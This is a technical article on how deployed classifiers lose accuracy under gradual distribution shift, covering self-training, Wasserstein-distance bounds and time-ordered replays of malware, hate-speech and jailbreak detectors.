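# Error accumulation in deployed classifiers under gradual distribution shift

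## Gradual shift and the ways a classifier's error grows

In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) trained a classifier to tell male from female students in American yearbook portraits from 1905 to 1935. It was right on 98% of other portraits from those years but on only 75% of portraits from 1969 to 1973. The portraits change little from one year to the next. In *A Century of Portraits*, Ginosar, Rakelly and colleagues (2015) trained a network to guess the year of such a portrait, and it mostly confused years that were close together.

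A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sensor reading, to one of a fixed set of classes. It learns its rule from correctly labelled examples, and the standard theory of why the rule works on new inputs assumes that they come from the same probability distribution as those examples. In use, the distribution often changes. Sensors age, roads look different in winter, and the neural signals that a brain-machine interface records change within a day. When such changes happen a little at a time, researchers call this gradual shift and model it as a sequence of distributions over inputs and labels, $P_0, P_1, \dots, P_T$, each close to the one before. Each distribution is called a domain. The source domain $P_0$ supplies the labelled training data, and the target domain $P_T$ is the one the classifier must eventually work on. Research on error accumulation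 studies how much accuracy the classifier loses over the whole sequence when each step alone causes only a small loss.

### What happens after deployment

How a classifier's error grows under gradual shift depends on what the operator does with it after deployment. The simplest choice is to leave it unchanged. The decision boundary of a frozen classifier, the surface in the input space where the prediction changes from one class to the other, stays fixed while the data drift across it. A mistake in March doesn't affect the predictions in April. April's error depends on the old boundary and April's data, so accuracy recovers if the data drift back, as seasonal data do.

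The operator may instead retrain the classifier on pseudo-labels, which are labels the classifier itself assigns to new, unlabelled inputs. In gradual self-training, the current classifier pseudo-labels each new batch, the operator trains a new classifier on that batch as though the labels were true, and the new classifier then labels the next batch. If 5% of the pseudo-labels in a batch of 10,000 are wrong, the new classifier trains on 500 wrong labels. A simple rule fitted to the whole batch may not reproduce these errors if they are scattered, but if they cluster on one side of the boundary, the new classifier can learn them and repeat them when it labels the next batch.

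Kumar and colleagues show that even without shift, one round of self-training can raise a classifier's average loss from $\alpha$ to $2\alpha$, while a frozen classifier stays at $\alpha$. The pseudo-labels are wrong on at most a share $\alpha$ of the inputs, the new classifier can have a loss of up to $\alpha$ against those pseudo-labels, and in the worst case the two add up. But on the yearbook portraits, gradual self-training ended with much higher accuracy than the frozen classifier, so this result is no argument for leaving classifiers alone.

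*Self-Training with Dynamic Weighting for Robust Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2025) relies on small shifts between consecutive domains to keep errors from accumulating. A smaller shift leaves more of the pseudo-labels correct, but smaller steps also mean more rounds of retraining, each of which can add errors. *Transfer learning via interpolating structures* (2026) treats both the shift accumulated along the chain and the spread of pseudo-label errors as important.

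Test-time adaptation is a faster relative of the same procedure. Here the model updates itself on the very inputs that it has to classify. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes offline versions, which collect the whole test set and pass over it several times before answering, from online versions, which update once per batch and answer straight away. Maharana, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision*, write the basic update as

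$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(x_t;\theta_t),$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for the model's parameters, $x_t$ for the current inputs, $\eta$ for the step size and $L$ for a loss that the model computes from its own outputs. No true label appears anywhere in it. Some methods skip explicit pseudo-labels and simply push the model towards more confident predictions, but confidence in a wrong answer grows in the same way as confidence in a right one. Early mistakes can therefore compound.

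If the operator can pay for fresh labels, the classifier's mistakes stay out of the training data, because the labels come from a source other than the classifier. But a few labels a week are rarely enough to train on, so the operator pools them with labels from earlier weeks, and the classifier partly fits a distribution that has since shifted. Continual learning methods, which train a model on one labelled task after another, also often pool old and new data, replaying stored examples so that the model retains what it learned earlier.

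Under gradual shift, a frozen classifier makes errors because its decision rule is out of date, while a classifier that receives fresh labels makes them because it still trains on old data. Only self-training and test-time adaptation feed the classifier's errors back into training. An operator who combines a few true labels with many pseudo-labels faces both old data and this feedback.

### What changes in the data

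The joint distribution of an input $x$ and its label $y$ factors in two ways, $P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y\mid x) = P(y)\,P(x\mid y)$, and the usual names for kinds of shift indicate which factor changes.

In covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct label for any given input does not. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a driving system that learned in clear weather and now encounters fog. In label shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before, as when a diagnostic model moves to a clinic where more of the patients are ill. In concept shift, the correct label for a given input changes. For example, the same features of a road surface should be labeled "safe" when it is dry and "unsafe" when it is wet.

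Definitions of concept shift differ on whether $P(x)$ may change. Maharana and colleagues require it to stay fixed, whereas *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) includes cases in which it changes too. The wider definition suits gradual shift better, since the inputs nearly always shift as well. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, describe a problem with measuring concept shift over long periods. Checking whether an input's label has changed requires knowing its old label. If the old distribution never produced anything like that input, $P(y\mid x)$ has no fixed value for it under that distribution, and the measured concept shift can be any number. To address this, Chen and Xia match new inputs with nearby old ones and compare the labels in each pair.

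In the main theorem on gradual self-training, Kumar and colleagues hold the class proportions fixed and let the inputs within each class move. This can change $P(y\mid x)$ too, because one class may move into a region that the other used to occupy, so the theorem covers more than covariate shift.

A common assumption is that data are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that no observation helps predict another and all come from the same distribution. Under gradual shift, the data are not identically distributed across steps. Independence can fail separately, as when consecutive frames from a car's camera mostly show the same kinds of object. The bounds for gradual self-training allow the distribution to change between steps but assume that the inputs within each step are i.i.d.

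### How far the data move

To say that two distributions are close, one needs a distance between them, and the choice has consequences. Picture a distribution as a heap of earth with a total mass of 1. A transport plan, or coupling, specifies how much of the mass at each point goes to each other point so that one heap turns into the other. The Wasserstein distance is the cost of the cheapest plan. Panaretos and Zemel (2018), in *Statistical Aspects of Wasserstein Distances*, define it for any $p \ge 1$ as

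$$W_p(P,Q)=\Big(\inf_{\gamma}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,x')\sim\gamma}\,\|x-x'\|^p\Big)^{1/p},$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans that turn $P$ into $Q$. With $p=1$ this is the average distance that the mass travels. As $p$ grows, long moves count for more, and in the limit only the longest one counts. Auricchio, Loli and Veneroni (2025), in *On the computation of the infinity Wasserstein distance*, describe $W_\infty$ accordingly: take the longest move in each plan, then pick the plan in which that move is shortest. It follows that $W_1$ is never larger than $W_\infty$.

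Total variation is the smallest share of probability mass that must move to turn one distribution into the other, however far it moves.

*On choosing and bounding probability metrics* (Gibbs and Su, 2002) cites a family of examples on which these measures differ. In one, all the mass starts at 0, then 1% moves to 100 and the rest stays. Only one transport plan exists, because all the mass starts at one point. Total variation is 0.01, since 1% of the mass moves. $W_1$ is $0.01 \times 100 = 1$, and $W_\infty$ is 100. For contrast, suppose all the mass moves from 0 to 0.01.

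| Change | Total variation | $W_1$ | $W_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the mass moves by 100 | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| All of the mass moves by 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The change in the upper row can spoil at most 1% of a frozen classifier's predictions, so total variation reflects the risk reasonably well, while $W_\infty$ greatly overstates it. Wang, Li and Zhao (2022) object to $W_\infty$ in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation* because a few outliers can make it enormous while $W_1$ stays small. In the lower row, total variation takes its largest possible value, even though a classifier whose boundary lies well away from the data would make no new mistakes.

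Self-training handles large jumps less well. Kumar and colleagues tested this on images of handwritten digits, using upright digits as the source and digits rotated by 55 to 60 degrees as the target. When the intermediate images rotated gradually, gradual self-training reached 87.9% accuracy on the target. When each step instead replaced another twentieth of the upright images with fully rotated ones, it reached 33.5%, about the same as self-training directly on the target. Total variation between steps was only 0.05 in the second version, but the images that changed went from upright to fully rotated in a single step.

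Wasserstein distances also satisfy the triangle inequality, so the direct distance from $P_0$ to $P_T$ is at most the sum of the distances between consecutive distributions. If $\Delta$ is the average distance per step, that sum, called the path length, is $T\Delta$. The path length is greater than the direct distance whenever the distribution reverses part of an earlier shift. An operator who sees only samples has to estimate all of these quantities.

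### Scores, margins and losses

Most of the theory deals with two classes, labelled $-1$ and $+1$. The classifier computes a score $h(x)$ and predicts its sign. A Lipschitz constant limits how much the score can change when the data move. If $h$ has Lipschitz constant $R$, moving an input by a distance $d$ changes its score by at most $Rd$.

The loss turns a score and a true label into a penalty. For the ramp loss, multiply the two to get $m = y\,h(x)$, which is positive when the prediction is right, and then take

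$$r(m) = \min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ 1-m\}\}.$$

With a true label of $+1$, a score of 1.2 has a ramp loss of 0 and a score of $-0.1$ has a ramp loss of 1. A score of 0.3 has a loss of 0.7 even though the prediction is correct, because the input lies too near the boundary. Every wrong prediction has a loss of 1, so the error rate can never exceed the average ramp loss, though it can be far below it. For example, a classifier that gives every input a score of 0.5 on the correct side makes no mistakes but has an average ramp loss of 0.5. Neither quantity can exceed 1, so an upper bound of 1 or more is vacuous, meaning that it gives no information.

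The margin is the distance that training is meant to keep between the data and the boundary. The score is 0 at the boundary, and an input has zero ramp loss only if its score reaches 1 on the correct side. Because the score changes by at most $R$ per unit of distance, such an input must be at least $1/R$ from the boundary, so the margin is $1/R$. An input at least this far from the boundary cannot cross it in a single step of less than $1/R$, and the guarantees for gradual self-training start from this fact.

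Kumar and colleagues write $\rho$ for the largest shift between neighbouring domains, measured as $W_\infty$ within each class. Wang and colleagues use the same letter for the Lipschitz constant of the loss, which bounds how fast the loss changes with the score or the label. To avoid confusion, let $s$ be the largest shift and $\lambda$ the Lipschitz constant. For the ramp loss, $\lambda = 1$ suffices.

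### An invented example

We can compare the bounds using a made-up classifier with 20 weekly steps after deployment ($T = 20$). Its initial ramp loss is 0.05, so its error rate starts at no more than 5%. Each week brings $n = 10{,}000$ unlabelled inputs, drawn independently from that week's distribution. All inputs lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, and $R = 1$. The joint distribution of inputs and labels moves by 0.01 a week in $W_1$, and no input within a class has to move farther than $s = 0.1$. Both figures hold if, for instance, a tenth of the inputs move by 0.1 each week and the rest stay put. In the basic version, the class proportions stay fixed.

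These values are convenient but unrealistic. With $R = 1$, two inputs of opposite classes that are both at the full margin must be at least 2 apart, which is the diameter of the unit ball. A ramp loss as low as 0.05 therefore means that nearly all of the data cluster towards two opposite poles.

The two measures of shift suggest very different forecasts. Based on $s$, an input that starts at the full margin could reach a frozen classifier's boundary in week 10, after ten moves of 0.1 in the same direction. The average input, as measured by $W_1$, has moved by at most 0.1 by that week, and the path length after all 20 weeks is 0.2.

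Wang and colleagues bound the effect of using old labels. Any classifier's loss on the newest distribution exceeds its loss on a pool of past ones by at most $\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}$ times the pool's average age in steps times the shift per step. If the operator pools the latest four weeks in equal parts, the average age is 1.5 weeks and the gap is at most $1.414 \times 1.5 \times 0.01 \approx 0.021$. Pooling 20 weeks raises the average age to 9.5 weeks and allows a gap of up to 0.134, more than twice the classifier's initial loss. Training on the newest week alone removes the gap but leaves the operator with the fewest labels.

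## Measuring past decline by replaying data in time order

Anyone with a few years of dated, labelled data can measure how fast a classifier's performance would have declined in the past. They train the classifier on the data up to some date, freeze it, and score it on each later period in turn. Unlike an audit of a running system, this replay needs no new labels.

The best-known case for testing in time order comes from malware research. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) re-tested two published malware detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, using 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious. Its main measure was the $F_1$ score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of flagged apps that are malicious) and recall (the share of malicious apps that the detector flags). With apps split at random into training and test sets, DREBIN scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid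 0.83. With training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016, DREBIN scored 0.58 and MaMaDroid 0.32.

### Why a random split hides the decline

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. A random split puts members of almost every family in both the training and test sets, so the detector is tested on relatives of apps it trained on. Once deployed, it will have to classify apps from families that did not exist when its training ended.

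Suppose a detector catches 95% of malware from families it has trained on and 40% of malware from new ones. It trains on one year of data, and over the next year new families supply a growing share of the malware:

| Quarter after training | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of malware from new families | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| Recall in a time-ordered test | 84% | 73% | 62% | 51% |
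| Recall with a random split | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The frozen detector loses 11 points a quarter, but the random split doesn't show this decline. Sorting the random split's results by date doesn't reveal it either, because the training set contains examples from every quarter.

Pendlebury and colleagues also tested two less obvious errors in handling dates. DREBIN scored 0.76 when trained on later apps and tested on earlier ones, and 0.77 when the malware and benign apps came from different years. In the second case, a detector can do well just by recognising an app's age, for instance from a programming interface that didn't exist when the malware was written.

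### Running the replay

1. Pick a cut-off date. Train only on items from before it whose labels had also arrived by then.
2. Freeze everything, including the choice of input features and the threshold for raising an alarm.
3. Divide the later data into equal periods. Within each one, take all classes from the same dates and in the proportions that the classifier would meet in use.
4. Score each period separately and put an interval around each score.
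5. Repeat from other cut-off dates.
6. For each period, train a comparison classifier on data from that period.

Labels often arrive late. Pendlebury and colleagues cite earlier work showing that antivirus verdicts on an app take about a year to settle, and they ended their dataset at December 2016 so that they could trust their test labels. But their training apps from late 2014 also have settled verdicts that nobody had at the end of 2014. Their detectors therefore probably learned from somewhat cleaner labels than a real operator would have had. An operator can avoid this by training on the labels as they stood at the cut-off, or by leaving out the last few months of training data before it.

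Some scores depend heavily on class proportions. Take a detector that flags 80% of malware and 5% of benign apps. If 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, it flags 80 of those and 45 benign ones, and its $F_1$ is 0.71. If 500 are malicious, its $F_1$ is 0.86. In *TESSERACT*, a version of MaMaDroid trained mostly on malware scored 0.30 on later apps when 10% of them were malicious and 0.96 when 90% were. The problem is worse when the proportions change from one period to the next, because the curve then bends for reasons unrelated to the detector's age. Recall and the false positive rate, the share of benign items that the detector flags, don't have this problem, so they are worth reporting separately.

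Suppose the operator in the invented example replays 20 past weeks with 400 labelled inputs in each, and the error rises by about half a point a week, from 5% to 15%. A 95% interval is about 2 points either way at the start and 3.5 at the end, so the first and last weeks will differ clearly but neighbouring weeks will be indistinguishable. This calculation assumes the inputs are independent. If many are near-copies, the true uncertainty is larger, and resampling whole families or whole days gives an interval that better reflects this uncertainty. Small samples can also distort a curve's shape. In *TESSERACT*, the detectors' performance drops in the last three months of the test, which Pendlebury and colleagues attribute partly to having fewer apps from those months.

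Even with good intervals, a replay from a single start date describes only one deployment. In *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) simulated 20,000 deployments with random start dates. They trained each model on one year of data and tested it on data from a random number of days later. They divided its error on that test set by its error at the time of training, plotted the ratio against the model's age, and drew curves through the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The gap between the outer curves shows how much the ratio depends on the start date. The same design can be used for classifiers, although the results don't carry over directly because these models predict quantities such as temperatures and flight delays.

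To compare detectors by a single number, Pendlebury and colleagues take the area under the performance curve, which they call area under time (AUT):

$$\mathrm{AUT}=\frac{\tfrac12 f_1+f_2+\dots+f_{N-1}+\tfrac12 f_N}{N-1}.$$

Here $f_k$ is the score in the $k$-th of $N$ test periods, and the first and last periods are given half weight. For the four quarters in the table above, the AUT of the detector's recall is 0.675. A detector that stayed at 67.5% throughout would have the same AUT, so the curve is still needed to see whether recall declined. Over 24 months, the AUT for $F_1$ was 0.58 for DREBIN, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network using the same inputs as DREBIN. But DREBIN beat the neural network in the first few months, which makes it the better choice for an operator who retrains often.

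### Telling age from a harder period

Error can rise because the classifier is getting old or because the new inputs are harder for any classifier. To tell which, train a comparison classifier on part of each period's data, using the same method and the same number of examples, and score both classifiers on the rest of that period. The comparison classifier is always up to date, so its error shows how hard the period is. The gap between the two is the cost of age. With invented error rates over four quarters, in per cent, the main patterns look like this:

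| What happened | Frozen classifier | Comparison classifier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady decline | 6, 8, 10, 12 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Jump | 5, 5, 11, 11 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 0, 6, 6 |
| Seasonal change and return | 5, 9, 9, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 4, 4, 0 |
| One harder quarter | 5, 5, 11, 5 | 5, 5, 11, 5 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Using several start dates also helps identify a jump in the data, because a jump affects every frozen classifier on the same calendar date, whether the classifier is two months old or ten. A claim that a change is seasonal needs at least two years of data, since one year can't distinguish a seasonal change from a temporary one-off disturbance.

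Research on hate speech shows how easy it is to misread a curve without this comparison. According to *HALTT* (2026), earlier studies consistently found that the performance of hate-speech classifiers drops sharply on text far in time from their training data. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 language models and moderation tools on Reddit posts from each year between 2017 and 2022. GPT-4o's $F_1$ on hateful posts fell from 0.76 to 0.60. But GPT-4o's training data run to October 2023, later than all of the posts, so the fall can't be explained by the posts being newer than its training data.

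Di Bonaventura and colleagues suggest that models rely on older meanings of words, which are more common in their training text. For example, a model may interpret "gammon" as ham and miss its newer use as a political insult. That may well be part of the explanation, but a change in the share of hateful posts could also affect the scores. FLAN-T5-small, a small model in the study, correctly flagged no hateful posts in any year, as would happen if it labelled every post non-hateful. If it did, its $F_1$ on the non-hateful posts depends only on how common they are, and the published scores imply that the share of hateful posts fell from about 50% in 2017 to about 29% in 2022.

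GPT-4o's scores for 2017 then imply that it flagged about 81% of hateful posts and 31% of the others. If both rates had stayed the same while the class proportions changed, its $F_1$ on hateful posts would still have dropped to about 0.63, which accounts for most of the fall. This rough calculation does not appear in *Hatevolution*, and it rests on a guess about how FLAN-T5-small behaved. It does fit the general pattern in the study, where most models got worse on hateful posts and better on the rest.

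*From Competition to Collaboration* (2026) compares two text classifiers trained on questions from the Stack Exchange forums, one trained once and the other retrained every quarter. It measures performance by ROC-AUC, the probability that a random positive example gets a higher score than a random negative one, which doesn't depend on the class proportions. The classifier trained once declines gradually, while the other improves sharply after each retraining. Each retraining uses all the data so far, so some of the gap may come from having more training data rather than more recent data.

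### Declines in different fields

Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled *Wild-Time*, a set of tests covering several kinds of data. They trained on the earlier years of each dataset and compared scores on held-out examples from those years with scores on later years. The table gives their results for ordinary training. Scores are accuracies in per cent, except for predicting deaths in hospital, which is measured by ROC-AUC times 100.

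| Task | Training years | Later years | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from yearbook portraits | 98.0 | 79.5 | 18.5 |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1 | 54.1 | 4.0 |
| Readmission to hospital | 73.0 | 61.3 | 11.7 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 18.0 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 9.0 |
| Field of a preprint from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 7.8 |

These periods differ a lot in length. The yearbook classifier was trained on portraits from before 1970 and tested on about four decades of later ones, while the satellite test covers only 2016 and 2017. Yearbook accuracy also doesn't fall steadily. It drops to 63% in the worst period, but is higher for 1991 to 1996 than for 1981 to 1986. Yao and colleagues tried a dozen other training methods meant to cope with such shifts, and none was consistently better than ordinary training.

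One can't use *Wild-Time* to estimate how common decline is, because Yao and colleagues only kept datasets that showed a substantial drop. Vela and colleagues instead chose 32 datasets from weather, air travel, finance and hospital operations that had no abrupt changes in the quantity to predict, and tried four types of model on each. They still found degradation in 91% of the 128 combinations. Some models got worse gradually, and others were fine for a year and then failed abruptly. In some cases the median error hardly moved but the spread between deployments grew, so an operator watching only the median would not have noticed the problem.

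The longest recent malware test is much harsher than *TESSERACT*. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, gathered over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with a gap in 2015. They trained detectors on 2013 and 2014. For LightGBM, a method that combines many decision trees, the results were:

| Test period | $F_1$ | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out months of 2013 and 2014 | 97.5% | 98.3% | 2.7% |
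| 2016 to 2017 | 59.5% | 49.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018 to 2025 | 47.2% | 35.9% | 1.3% |

$F_1$ varies widely around these averages, with a standard deviation of about 28 points in both later periods. It falls sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovers between 2019 and 2022, and falls sharply again from 2023 to 2024.

The class mix probably exaggerates both of the sharp drops in $F_1$. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and benign apps, which is far from the proportions on real phones, but they couldn't find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 onwards, and both drops involve those years. Apps from the second half of 2024 were also less than a year old when *LAMDA* appeared in May 2025, so their antivirus verdicts may not have settled. But the class mix can't explain the fall in recall, which left the detector missing nearly two thirds of the malware by the later years.

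Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested a detector for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a language model past its safety training. They trained it on one month of prompts from early 2023 and scored it on the following nine months. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. For comparison, they retrained a copy every week on true labels. With the threshold set so that 0.1% of harmless prompts would raise an alarm, the original detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test and the retrained copy caught 99.7%. Later jailbreaks were evidently not much harder to detect for a classifier that had seen recent ones.

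Most of the jailbreaks in this test are simulated, though. About 3,000 of the 3,900 come from 76 prompts on a website where users voted for the ones that worked. Piet and colleagues drew ten prompts a day, favouring those that had many votes or were gaining them quickly, and attached a different harmful request to each. So the timing reflects votes rather than actual use, and the test provides much less independent evidence than 3,900 separate jailbreaks would.

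Other tests of this kind are hard to find because most jailbreak datasets have no dates. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) includes a test on what it calls a temporal corpus, but the test inserts known jailbreaks into a stream after step 500, regardless of when people wrote them. These jailbreaks may be older than the classifier's training data.

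### From a past curve to a forecast

In most cases, the malware and jailbreak detectors missed more attacks over time without raising many more false alarms, probably because attackers have a reason to change their behavior and ordinary users mostly don't. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor metric to monitor. In *LAMDA*, LightGBM's accuracy fell only from 98% to 84% while its recall fell from 98% to 36%.

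Android malware detectors also declined sharply at first. Haque and colleagues ran the same kind of test on an older dataset, API Graph, training on data from 2012. $F_1$ fell from 86% in 2013 to 67% in 2014, then averaged 68% over 2015 to 2018. A straight line through the 2013 and 2014 scores would have predicted an $F_1$ of 10% by 2017.

Some models hardly declined. In the study by Vela and colleagues, the errors of some models for weather and patient traffic stayed flat for several years even though the data shifted. On one dataset a neural network began to fail after a year while a linear model remained accurate, so the rate of decline depends on the model as well as the data. In *Hatevolution*, the $F_1$ of Perspective API, a widely used moderation tool, showed no steady trend on hateful posts. It was 0.49 in 2017, 0.51 in 2021 and 0.44 in 2022. In the extended version of *TESSERACT*,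 which takes the Android data up to 2018, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) report that drift is less pronounced in malicious Windows programs and PDF files.

This makes extrapolation risky. An operator looking at *LAMDA* in 2022 would have seen several years of recovery, just before another sharp fall. Repeating the simulation from different start dates doesn't solve this, because every simulated deployment draws on the same stretch of history, which may contain nothing like the next change. A theoretical limit on the decline avoids this problem only by assuming a limit on how far the data can shift.

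Replays of attack detectors are also limited because the attackers in the data had never encountered the detector under test. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't know about the detector or adapt to it. Once a detector is in use, people whose prompts it blocks will try something else and keep whatever works. Its misses may then increase faster than in any replay, even if the detector, the training data and the users are otherwise the same.

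## Bounding the error of a classifier left unchanged

The simplest theoretical limit on a frozen classifier's decline comes from an inequality that bounds the rise in average loss using a distance between the old and new distributions. Wang and colleagues prove this inequality as a lemma and use it to limit the effect of pooling old labels and to analyse self-training.

### From distance to loss

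Let $P$ and $Q$ be two joint distributions of inputs and labels, and let $\varepsilon_P(h)$ be the average loss of the classifier $h$ on $P$. Take any transport plan $\gamma$ that turns $P$ into $Q$. It pairs each example $(x,y)$ from $P$ with an example $(x',y')$ from $Q$, so the difference between the two average losses equals the average difference within the pairs. This gives

$$\begin{aligned}
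|\varepsilon_Q(h)-\varepsilon_P(h)| &\le \mathbb{E}_\gamma\,|\ell(h(x'),y')-\ell(h(x),y)| \\
&\le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\,|h(x')-h(x)|+|y'-y|\,\big] \\
&\le \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\big[\,R\,\|x'-x\|+|y'-y|\,\big] \\
&\le \lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\;\,\mathbb{E}_\gamma\sqrt{\|x'-x\|^2+|y'-y|^2}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line holds because the size of an average is at most the average size. The second changes the score and then the label, and the loss changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of either. The third uses the classifier's own Lipschitz constant, and the fourth is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. What remains on the right is the average distance that the plan moves an example, counting both its input and its label. Since the argument works for every plan, it works for the cheapest one, and

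$$|\varepsilon_Q(h)-\varepsilon_P(h)|\;\le\;\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\;W_1(P,Q)\;\le\;\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\;W_p(P,Q).$$

The distance here is between joint distributions. The labels $-1$ and $+1$ are 2 apart, so an example whose label flips moves by 2 even if its input stays the same.

By the triangle inequality, the distance from $P_0$ to $P_T$ is at most the path length $T\Delta$, so

$$\varepsilon_{P_T}(h)\le \varepsilon_{P_0}(h)+\lambda\sqrt{R^2+1}\;T\Delta .$$

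In the weekly example, with $\lambda=1$, the loss after 20 weeks is at most $0.05+1.414\times0.20\approx0.33$. The bound becomes vacuous in week 68.

We can tighten this bound if examples keep their labels as they move, as they do when a tenth of the inputs move by 0.1 each week. The label term then disappears, the constant drops to $\lambda R=1$, and the bound after 20 weeks is 0.25. The error rate can get that high. Suppose 5% of the inputs start on the wrong side and the rest sit exactly at the full margin. Over the first ten weeks, a tenth of the inputs move straight to the boundary, and another tenth do the same over the next ten. The weekly shift never exceeds 0.01, but after 20 weeks 25% of the inputs are either wrong or at the boundary. Lowering the bound therefore requires further assumptions about the shift.

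The path-length bound is also loose when a shift reverses. If the data drift away for ten weeks and return over the next ten, the direct distance is 0 and the loss is back at 0.05, but the path-length bound is still 0.33.

### Error rates and the jump at the boundary

The error rate is the average of the 0–1 loss, which is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. This loss has no Lipschitz constant because it jumps when the score passes through zero. If every input lies 0.001 from the boundary, a shift of 0.002 can take the error rate from 0 to 100%. The inequality therefore bounds the error rate indirectly, through the average ramp loss, which is never smaller than the error rate.

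Using the ramp loss in place of the error makes the bound looser. If every input has a score of 0.5 on the correct side, the bound starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.78 after 20 weeks, even though the classifier starts with no errors. Rescaling the scores can tighten the bound, since multiplying every score by the same positive number leaves the predictions unchanged. If we double the scores, the ramp loss falls to 0 and $R$ rises to 2, so the bound after 20 weeks is $2.236\times0.20\approx0.45$. Tripling the original scores gives 0.63. The operator can use whichever scale gives the lowest bound.

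Kumar and colleagues get from ramp loss to error rate by a different argument, based on the largest move $s$. If the class proportions stay fixed, then after $t$ weeks no input within a class needs to have moved farther than $ts$, and no score has changed by more than $Rts$. Only inputs that began with a margin score $y\,h(x)$ of $Rts$ or less can now be wrong. Each of those had a ramp loss of at least $1-Rts$ at the start. If the average ramp loss was $\alpha$, their share of the data is at most

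$$\frac{\alpha}{1-Rts},$$

provided that $Rts<1$. (The lemma as Kumar and colleagues state it covers a single step and has an extra factor of 2, but their proof gives the smaller figure.) The two limits on the error rate compare as follows in the weekly example:

| Week | From $W_1$ | From $s$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.4% | 5.6% |
| 5 | 12.1% | 10.0% |
| 6 | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| 7 | 14.9% | 16.7% |
| 9 | 17.7% | 50.0% |
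| 10 | 19.1% | none |
| 20 | 33.3% | none |

The error bound from $s$ is lower for the first six weeks. It then rises quickly, and from week 10 it no longer constrains the error, because by then an input could have moved across the whole margin.

### A classifier that fails in two steps

Kumar and colleagues construct a case in which that happens to every input at once. The inputs are points in the plane and $R=1$, so the margin is 1. Half the data are at one point with label $+1$, and the other half are at the opposite point with label $-1$. The classifier uses the second coordinate as its score.

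| Distribution | Point labelled $+1$ | Its score | Ramp loss | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $P_0$ | $(1,\,1)$ | $1$ | $0$ | 0% |
| $P_1$ | $(1,\,1/3)$ | $1/3$ | $2/3$ | 0% |
| $P_2$ | $(1,\,-1/3)$ | $-1/3$ | $1$ | 100% |

The points labelled $-1$ are mirror images, so they behave the same way. Each step is $2/3$, less than the margin, and the class proportions never change, yet the classifier makes no errors at the start and misclassifies every point after two steps. After the first step, the error rate is still 0, although the margin has shrunk by two thirds. Ramp loss increases at that step, but computing it requires labels.

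A classifier that used the first coordinate would be right throughout. We can't tell from the labelled data from $P_0$ which of the two is better, since both classify $P_0$ perfectly with the same margin. Maximizing the margin on $P_0$ would produce a classifier that adds the two coordinates, and this classifier is still correct on $P_2$. But if the drift continues for two more steps of the same length, it gets everything wrong too.

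### The bound of Ben-David and colleagues

The best-known alternative comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It works with error rates directly, so it needs no Lipschitz constants. Let $\mathcal H$ be the set of classifiers under consideration, and define the divergence between two distributions by how differently they treat disagreements between pairs of classifiers:

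$$d(P,Q)=2\sup_{g,g'\in\mathcal H}\big|P(g\ne g')-Q(g\ne g')\big| .$$

Now pick any classifier $g$ in $\mathcal H$. If $h$ is wrong on an example from $Q$, then either $g$ is wrong there or the two disagree, and so

$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{err}_Q(h)&\le \mathrm{err}_Q(g)+Q(h\ne g)\\
&\le \mathrm{err}_Q(g)+P(h\ne g)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)\\
&\le \mathrm{err}_Q(g)+\mathrm{err}_P(g)+\mathrm{err}_P(h)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q).
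\end{aligned}$$

The last line holds because two classifiers with two classes can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Choosing the best $g$ gives

$$\mathrm{err}_Q(h)\le \mathrm{err}_P(h)+\tfrac12 d(P,Q)+J,\qquad J=\min_{g\in\mathcal H}\big[\mathrm{err}_P(g)+\mathrm{err}_Q(g)\big].$$

The divergence depends only on inputs, so an operator can estimate it without labels. The joint error $J$ is the combined error of the classifier that does best across both distributions. Computing it requires $\mathrm{err}_Q(g)$, and therefore labels from $Q$. In practice, people assume that $J$ is small, meaning that one classifier can still work for both the old and the new data.

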